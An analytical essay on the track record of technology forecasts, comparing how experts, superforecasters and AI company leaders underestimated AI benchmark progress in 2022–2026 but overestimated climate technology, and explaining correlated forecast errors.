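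If something predicted for 2000 still hadn't happened in 2018, the forecast was at least 18 years too early. If half of the 236 forecasts and all of the 187 were too early, they make up 72% of the total. The true share is lower, because some of the 187 were about quantities or conditions that were supposed to stay the same, so they had no event that could come late, but it is very likely still more than half.

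The RAND forecasts from 1964 show how misleading the average error can be. The 19 expert forecasts that came true did so about six years earlier than predicted, which makes the experts look too cautious. But another 39 hadn't come true at all, so their predicted dates were too early. Moving all the dates in one direction would have improved one group of forecasts while making the other worse.

In other collections, as in Mullins's, milestones forecast for a specific date have more often come late or not at all than early. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations failed to arrive by 2000, and most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were false. Finley and Parente's health professionals were right about 80% of the time, but their mistakes were mainly developments they expected that never came.

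The same record is much weaker evidence of whether people expected too much progress overall. A list of predicted arrivals can't include the inventions its author never thought of, and Kott and Perconti point out that studies like theirs don't count them. One reader of *Futurism's Track Record* considers failing to predict home computers and the web worse than predicting something that falls short. Another replies that a short story from 1946 had described networked home computers and something like a search engine. Given enough stories, almost any invention will appear in one of them, so a fair count would need lists of forecasts and inventions that were compiled independently.

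## How forecasts made since 2022 have turned out so far

Forecasts made since 2022 are easier to judge than Kahn and Wiener's because most of them come with a probability and resolution criteria. But most of those with known outcomes covered only one to three years. Forecasters have usually expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, while on energy technology they have still expected progress too early, which was the most common error in the older collections.

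### The first XPT results

The XPT's 169 participants finished forecasting in October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects including AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to four AI results that later occurred.

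| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the figure is presumably the chance forecasters gave of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. Calibrated forecasters would average about 50% on this measure over many questions, because some results would be better than they expected and others worse. Both groups were well below 50%, the superforecasters much further below.

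In climate technology, by contrast, forecasters expected too much progress. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

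The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may owe as much to enthusiasm for their subject as to knowledge of it. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

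Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting "no change" or continuing the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend. These comparisons combine all the topics, and "no change" would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks.

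The institute also wanted to know whether accuracy on near-term questions could show whose views on human extinction or other disasters by 2100 to trust. It couldn't, because accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of these risks. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the rest.

### AI benchmarks

Forecasters had already made the same error in contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on benchmarks such as MATH fell in the extreme upper tail of the predictions by AI experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters, recruited through the platform Hypermind, were the furthest off. They underestimated progress again in the second year, when machine learning researchers did better than before. The combined Metaculus forecast and Steinhardt's own were the best calibrated.

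Forecasters who expected very rapid progress did better over a single year. In an open 2025 survey by AI Digest, half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
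| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% by the time the organizers updated the figures on the survey page, so some forecasts were less bold than the starting scores suggest. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. As in the XPT, accuracy on near-term questions was little guide to whose longer-range views were right.

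LEAP's panelists looked further ahead, and AI progress exceeded several of their forecasts within months. Benjamin Todd compared the panel's forecasts with the outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and joined the panel that August, so the conclusion fits a view he already held. But he also lists his own errors, and LEAP's publications confirm most of the forecasts he cites.

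| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| The same by the end of 2030 | 33% (experts) | The same |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| US work assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
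| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |

The clearest error was on FrontierMath. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed that level about a year after they answered. The public's median was 50%. Todd forecast 97% for 2030, which was nearly right, but only 32% by the end of 2026. The best model had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

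The median forecast gave AI five years to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. That was much too slow, though the size of the error is less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems shortly after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader's comment under the institute's post points out that the set on which the leading models had been tested had just 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The question also counts the best result on any set, so luck can only raise the outcome.

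The experts who forecast METR time horizons in spring 2026 had seen most of this progress, yet a model nearly reached their end-of-year median before the survey closed. Todd's forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would handle tasks of 8 hours or more at the same success rate. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, while the median superforecaster put the date at 2028, so the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 hours takes less than one and a half doublings.

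### Use, revenue and the economy

The forecast for AI-assisted work was too low, but this is weak evidence that the panelists misjudged. The institute had shown them a starting figure of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early version of a working paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. So when the panelists forecast 4% for the end of 2025, they were predicting that the share would double from a figure that was probably too low. If 4.1% is right and comparable with Todd's 5.7%, the share grew by about 40%. It now has to grow by about 26% a year to reach the median expert's forecast of 18% by the end of 2030.

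The revenue forecasts were more clearly wrong. The 421 respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of that year, but the result was $30.4 billion. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies in 2026 may be too high, though he expects the result to fall within his stated range.

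Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. They deserve some credit for not assuming that impressive benchmark scores would quickly change the economy, but simply predicting no change would have done as well. Some overestimated how much people would care about AI. The 2025 respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, and about 0.6% did.

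An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, the economic indicators. Raising every AI forecast because of the benchmark record would have made several of those forecasts worse.

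The 2025 respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for the cybersecurity rating, 65% for the rating of models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for the rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

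### The Millennium Prize Problems

The largest error concerned mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In December 2024 ESPAI's respondents said when they expected AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of these, and Todd reports that their median was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. If respondents had thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by then.

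LEAP asked 277 experts a related question in August and September 2025. Their median probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

The first two medians are close to a simple base rate for a solution by anyone, with or without AI. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which gives a chance of another of about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. A base rate from a single event is very uncertain, but the comparison shows how little the typical expert expected AI to add before 2030.

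In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. Experts with low forecasts tended to think that the problems needed new concepts rather than skilled use of known techniques. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Todd, who gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, had also expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

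OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year after the survey. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, a group of about 10,000 AI agents reached a solution on 5 September 2026, after 88 hours, and took another 17 hours to turn it into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three days later, OpenAI published both versions in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), showing that the flow can break down in a finite time.

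On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, and wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. The next day, the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

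A computer can certify a proof before anyone fully understands it. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, too many for a person to check by hand. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof, and researchers are trying to turn it into shorter explanations that specialists can follow.

The date on which a forecast question resolves depends on which of these events its criteria require.

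| What has to happen | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system finds a proof | Navier–Stokes | 5 September 2026 |
| A company announces it | Navier–Stokes | 8 September 2026 |
| Outside groups confirm a computer-checked proof | Riemann hypothesis | 21 November 2026 |
| Mathematicians understand and accept the argument | Riemann hypothesis | Not yet in late November 2026 |
| The Clay Institute awards the prize | Riemann hypothesis | November 2028 at the earliest |

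The last date follows from the prize rules. Techno-Science lists a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. An award in November 2028 would therefore have required a qualifying journal to publish the proof on the day it was announced. The only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after publication, and a similar delay would push this one past 2030. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", and the institute hadn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize.

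Even the rule "credible news reports confirm it" could have given two answers on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement. Quanta Magazine reported the problem as solved in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), while The Straits Times reported only OpenAI's claim in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

LEAP's median expert gave 10% for 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.81 if a proof is enough and 0.01 if the Clay Institute has to award the prize. Many of the experts with low forecasts had said that the two-year rule made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, so their answers may be little evidence of their view of AI. But a delay of two years, or even seven, explains very little of the 28-year error in ESPAI's forecast of 2054.

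### AI 2027 and the company leaders

*AI 2027* gives no probabilities to score, but the dates of its events can be compared with actual progress. In February 2026, its writers estimated that progress had reached about two-thirds of the expected pace, according to the Observer. Todd cites a figure of 70% to 90% by October. At that speed, an event that the scenario places 12 months after its publication takes 13 to 17 months. The scenario was therefore too fast, but it was much closer than most expert forecasts about AI.

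The estimates come from the scenario's own writers, and they depend on which events go into the average. Some predictions were too slow. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Other predicted events haven't happened, such as the Chinese government bringing the country's leading AI projects together by mid-2026.

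Company leaders have a worse record when judged by whether the event happened by the date they gave. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 public predictions about AI that it tracks, and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, which failed on most readings, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Altman's miss may be partly due to wording, since agents became very useful to programmers, while those for shopping and web browsing had trouble attracting users. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than what the same people say on other occasions.

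Hassabis also missed, because a rival company solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 20 months after his statement. But AI solved it only about two months later than he forecast.

Todd judges the company leaders more kindly. He thinks someone who heard them promise something in six months, and expected it in six to 18 months, would have done well. He judges them by how late the event came, which is compatible with the ledger's count of misses. Dividing the time a milestone took by the time forecast for it puts leaders and experts on the same scale. A result above 1 means the milestone came later than forecast, and a result below 1 means it came earlier.

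| Forecast | Time forecast | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI median, AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones | About 29 years | 1.7 years | 0.06 |
| LEAP experts' median, 75% on FrontierMath | About 5.4 years | Under 1.2 years | About 0.2 |
| *AI 2027*, overall pace | 12 months | 13–17 months | 1.1–1.4 |
| Hassabis, Navier–Stokes | 12–18 months | 20 months | 1.1–1.7 |
| Company leaders in general, by Todd's estimate | 6 months | 6–18 months | 1–3 |

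On these milestones, the leaders were closer than the experts, but the comparison favors the leaders because it covers only milestones that have since been reached. Musk's prediction has no ratio yet. In June 2026 he said AI that is smarter than humans in every way was a year or two away, according to NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways*. If it takes another ten years, the leaders' average will be much worse.

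The leaders' most important forecasts are still open. Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) quotes Amodei in January 2026 as saying that models "might be 6 to 12 months away" from doing all of a software engineer's work, which puts the later deadline in January 2027. He also said he didn't expect his earlier forecast, of a model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027, to be far off. Altman has said that AGI could come as early as 2028. Being right to within a year about narrower milestones is some evidence in the leaders' favor, but it doesn't show that their AGI forecasts will be as accurate.

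### Why the early results are a biased sample

Some forecasts for 2030 have already proved too slow, but hardly any can yet be proved too fast, because most of the questions can't resolve as "no" until the deadline. Until then, even a perfectly calibrated panel can look inaccurate. Suppose a panel gives each of ten milestones a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and three of them do. If the first arrives in 2026, the only question settled by the end of that year is one that resolved as "yes" after the panel gave it a 30% chance.

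Results with a fixed measurement date don't have this problem, and they still show that forecasters underestimated AI. They include the XPT's three benchmarks, the end-of-2025 scores and that year's revenue. The olympiad result does have the problem, because XPT participants predicted the year in which AI would win gold, and that question can't resolve until AI wins. Excluding it raises the average probabilities for the AI outcomes to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, which doesn't change the conclusion.

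The settled questions also tend to be about things that are easy to measure over short periods. Many of LEAP's forecasts for 2030 are about slower changes outside the laboratory. The median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity, self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips, and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship daily. Any of these changes could still happen more slowly than forecast. *2025 in AI predictions* also describes a significant cluster of forecasts, made in 2025, that expect very large effects by 2030, and those effects could come more slowly too.

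The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and the cost of green hydrogen. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, and that would have to fall by about 20% a year to reach $2 by 2030.

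## Why the forecasts in one list tend to err together

A better way of training AI models would bring many AI milestones forward, and a shortage of chips would delay many of them. A single development can therefore make a forecaster do very well or very badly on a whole list.

Suppose someone gives each of ten milestones a 70% chance, and these probabilities are correct. The expected number of arrivals is seven whether or not the milestones are related, but the spread around seven depends on how closely they are related. For n milestones with the same probability p, where every pair has correlation ρ,

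standard deviation of the count = √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

For ten independent milestones, this is 1.4. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is 3.4.

A shared pace of progress can produce such a correlation. Say there is a 70% chance of a fast decade, in which each milestone has a 91% chance of arriving, and a 30% chance of a slow one, in which each has a 21% chance. Each milestone still has a 70% chance overall, and the correlation between any two is 0.49.

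| Of ten milestones | Independent | Shared pace |
|---|---|---|
| All ten arrive | 3% | 27% |
| Exactly seven arrive | 27% | 3% |
| Five or fewer arrive | 15% | 30% |
| Two or fewer arrive | 0.2% | 19% |

When the milestones share a pace, an average of seven still arrive, but the actual number is almost never seven. This perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 30% chance of seeing five or fewer arrive, which gives a Brier score worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Forecaster C saw only five of ten 80% forecasts come true. A similar two-speed decade with a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of a calibrated forecaster doing this badly from about 3% to about 20%, so C's bad score is much weaker evidence of bad calibration. Good scores are also weaker evidence of good calibration, because someone who gave 95% to everything would look close to calibrated in every fast decade.

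If a list has n milestones and the average correlation between pairs of forecast errors is ρ, the list is as informative about calibration as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent milestones.

| Correlation between each pair | List of 10 is worth | List of 100 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If the errors of the forecasts in a list have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, ten milestones provide less evidence than two independent ones, and adding ninety more barely helps. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true correlation is hard to estimate from a single list because all its milestones were affected by the same decade's events.

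### One doubling time, many dates

Milestones that depend on the same growth rate are especially likely to arrive or fail together. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. Reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, takes log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) = 6.2 more doublings. The table gives arrival dates for this and three other task lengths at three constant doubling times.

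| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a month's work) | 2.6 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 500 hours (three months) | 4.2 | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 | Early 2033 |
| 10,000 hours (five years) | 8.5 | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 |

This calculation is not a forecast, because any of these rates could change. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the METR time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which is close to doubling every seven months. Doubling every twelve months would be a marked slowdown.

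All four milestones are reached by the end of 2030 at the fastest rate, three at the middle rate and only one at the slowest. The 2,000-hour milestone is reached by then only if the doubling time is under about 8 months. Someone who expects a doubling time of 12 months, when it turns out to be 3.6, will be wrong about three milestones because of that one mistake.

An error in the starting point also moves all the dates, though usually by less. In an earlier task set, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data. Its doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make METR's time horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings.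 If that error applies to the 27-hour starting point, and doubling takes seven months, the 2,000-hour milestone could arrive as early as October 2029 or as late as March 2031, after the deadline.

The doubling time may also change. Zvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. For example, if the next doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches 2,000 hours around September 2029, or around August 2031 if each takes 10% more.

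Researchers already disagree about whether AI is speeding up its own development. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI-assisted research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A forecaster who sides with METR will probably give higher probabilities to nearly everything on a list of AI milestones than one who sides with the economists.

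### Why AI forecasts came out too slow

In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd writes that his forecasts from that time were often halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one, and that progress then stayed on the faster one. He also underestimated the chance that progress would speed up further.

A forecaster who doesn't know which of two trends will hold can reasonably average them. Suppose AI can now complete 5-hour tasks, and the forecaster thinks doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months are equally likely. In a year, AI will be able to complete tasks of about 50 hours on the fast trend or 16 hours on the slow one, so a middle forecast of 29 hours will be wrong either way. The forecaster's middle estimates for every other quantity that depends on the same trend will also be wrong, all in the same direction. Todd's misses on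 several benchmarks are therefore closer to one wrong guess about the trend than to several separate errors.

There were still good reasons for doubt a year later. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its abilities ended. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

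In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the METR time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The older trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she raised her median because progress might have sped up. In March, after the Opus 4.6 estimate, she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original median. The comparison is loose because METR had switched to new and harder tasks by then, but her compromise between the older trend and a faster one looks better than it did in March.

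Todd's other explanation is that he misread steady progress on a logarithmic scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large on that scale as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. Anyone who makes this error will expect too little progress on every benchmark that starts with a low score.

The logarithmic reading also fails at high scores, because a score of 60% cannot double. Assuming that progress comes in equal steps of log-odds avoids this problem. Say a score rises from 2% to 10% in a year. A straight line gives 18%, 26% and 34% for the next three years, while equal steps in log-odds give 38%, 77% and 95%. The largest annual gains come in the middle of the scale, just after a forecaster using a straight line would have concluded that the test is hard. But a benchmark may not follow this curve. Its questions may get much harder towards the end, and equal gains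 in score may not represent equal gains in ability.

The evidence that this mistake mattered is one forecaster's account of his own reasoning. The mistake also can't explain errors on questions without a score, such as the survey respondents' forecast that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054.

A more general explanation is that superforecasters habitually expect the status quo to continue. Most events they are asked about, such as wars and changes of government, don't happen by the deadline, so a forecaster can build an excellent record by doubting dramatic change. The habit works well for most subjects, which is partly why "no change" and trend extrapolation did so well in the XPT.

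These two rules give very different forecasts for AI benchmarks. If a score has been doubling every year, a forecaster who treats its present *level* as normal will predict no change and badly underestimate progress, while one who treats its present *growth rate* as normal will predict another doubling and may do quite well. The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts to all four AI results in the XPT, which suggests that more of them treated the level as normal.

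But the same superforecasters expected about 32 times as much carbon capture as occurred in 2024. If trust in the status quo dominated their judgement on every subject, they should have underestimated carbon capture too.

### Why other forecasts come out too fast

A hydrogen plant needs permits, cheap power, working equipment, financing and customers. If each has an 80% chance of being in place by 2030, and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A forecaster who judges each requirement likely and answers "70%" overestimates the plant's chances. The same error will recur throughout a list of projects that each have many requirements.

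People can also make the reverse mistake of treating requirements as independent when they are not. If one government subsidy would secure all five requirements, the chance of having them all could be as high as 80%. A sceptic who lists ten requirements at 80% each, and multiplies them without considering this dependence, gets 11%. Bad multiplication therefore makes forecasts too early when people judge by overall impression, and too late when they work from a long list of obstacles. It can explain a shared error in one direction only if there is evidence of which method the forecasters used.

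The planning fallacy is the tendency to estimate how long a project will take from its plan instead of from how long similar projects took. It fits the company leaders best, since they were forecasting their own companies' work. But on milestones reached so far, their errors were small compared with most outsiders' errors in the opposite direction. The fallacy also doesn't directly explain why XPT participants were too optimistic about hydrogen, because most of them presumably weren't building the plants. They may have trusted the builders' announced schedules.

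A forecaster who is right about what a technology can do may still be wrong about when people will use it. Naam compares estimates based on METR's tasks with data on how AI performs on real work at Google and OpenAI. After Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings in task length, which is 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and almost three years if each takes seven. If Naam is right, anyone who applies METR's figures to ordinary work will forecast every job-automation milestone too early by a similar amount.

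The two figures describe different tasks, and the 80% standard makes the real-world numbers look especially small. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents are therefore improving quickly at real work too, but very unevenly. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

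Work that needs judgement is further behind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

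Confusing capability with use does not fully explain recent panel forecasts, because most panelists correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now and underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. The confusion seems more common among readers of the forecasts than among the panelists.

Money and publicity can both encourage optimistic forecasts. A company that needs investors benefits if they believe its technology is close, and a conference speaker who predicts a revolution gets more attention than one who predicts slow progress. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. They also note that forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict. An optimistic forecast could, for example, attract the investment that makes it come true.

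Concern for reputation can also make people too cautious. Many readers of Todd's March 2025 article accused him of believing AI companies' hype, yet his forecasts turned out too slow. A researcher who fears that reaction may predict slower progress in every forecast, and colleagues who share the fear will do the same. Incentives therefore explain why members of a group err together better than they explain whether forecasters in general predict progress that is too fast or too slow.

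The forecasts that reach the public are often the boldest, which creates a bias even if forecasters as a group have none. Suppose 20 people each name a year for cheap hydrogen, and their answers scatter around the true year with a standard deviation of five years. The average answer will be about right, but the earliest will typically be about nine years too early. If a journalist quotes the earliest answer for each of ten technologies, the dates will be too early throughout the list.

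Choosing examples after the outcome is known can make bold forecasters look better than they are. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy". It is now an example of foresight, but anyone choosing examples today knows which forecast came true. Such selection doesn't affect a survey that asks everyone the same questions and publishes all the answers, so it can't explain the XPT's error on hydrogen.

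### Benchmarks and hydrogen plants

XPT participants expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much in climate technology. A laboratory can test a new model on a benchmark as soon as it finishes training, and a record score meets the milestone even if nobody ever uses the model. Progress on the climate questions, however, depended on building physical plants. The direct air capture question counted tonnes of carbon dioxide, so even a machine that worked perfectly would have added almost nothing unless someone had paid to build it in large numbers.

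In effect, the XPT asked about capability in AI and deployment in carbon capture. The causes of underestimating progress are strongest for capability, because scores can grow exponentially and the trend can change within a year. A forecaster who relies on the present level will miss both. The causes of overestimating progress are strongest for deployment, because it requires many steps to succeed in order and on schedule.

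AI companies could also aim directly at the benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. The companies had targeted both subjects, in which a computer can check answers automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Hydrogen companies can also aim for a target, such as $2 a kilogram, but they can't test thousands of plants in a week.

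This explanation is a hypothesis, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports the sizes of the climate errors but not their causes. It also implies that forecasts of AI *use* should err as the hydrogen forecasts did, which doesn't fit the growth in AI companies' revenue. AI software may be a special case, since people can start using it without building anything. A better test would ask both kinds of question about both subjects. For hydrogen, it could ask about the record efficiency of equipment in a laboratory as well as the price at a working plant.

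Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. A forecaster who expected far too few of five AI milestones and far too many of five energy milestones might still have the total right. But mixing subjects makes a list more informative. If forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 within a subject and none between subjects, ten milestones at 70%, five in each subject, provide as much information as 3.3 independent milestones, compared with 1.8 if all ten were about AI. The gain may be smaller if the subjects are not fully independent, for example because AI helps engineers design better equipment or because data centers compete with hydrogen plants for electricity.

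### Asking about the common cause

A list of separate probabilities doesn't show what the forecaster thinks the milestones have in common. An organizer can find out by asking for the same forecast under several assumptions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, did this for the US economy, using LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid AI scenarios. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours.

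Respondents first gave their overall forecasts for 2030. They then forecast the same quantities assuming each scenario, and gave the probability of each scenario. The survey included a reminder that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay the use of AI. The table shows the economists' average probability for each scenario, followed by their median forecasts for 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No assumption |
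|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Share of US electricity used by AI | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Annual growth in labor productivity | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
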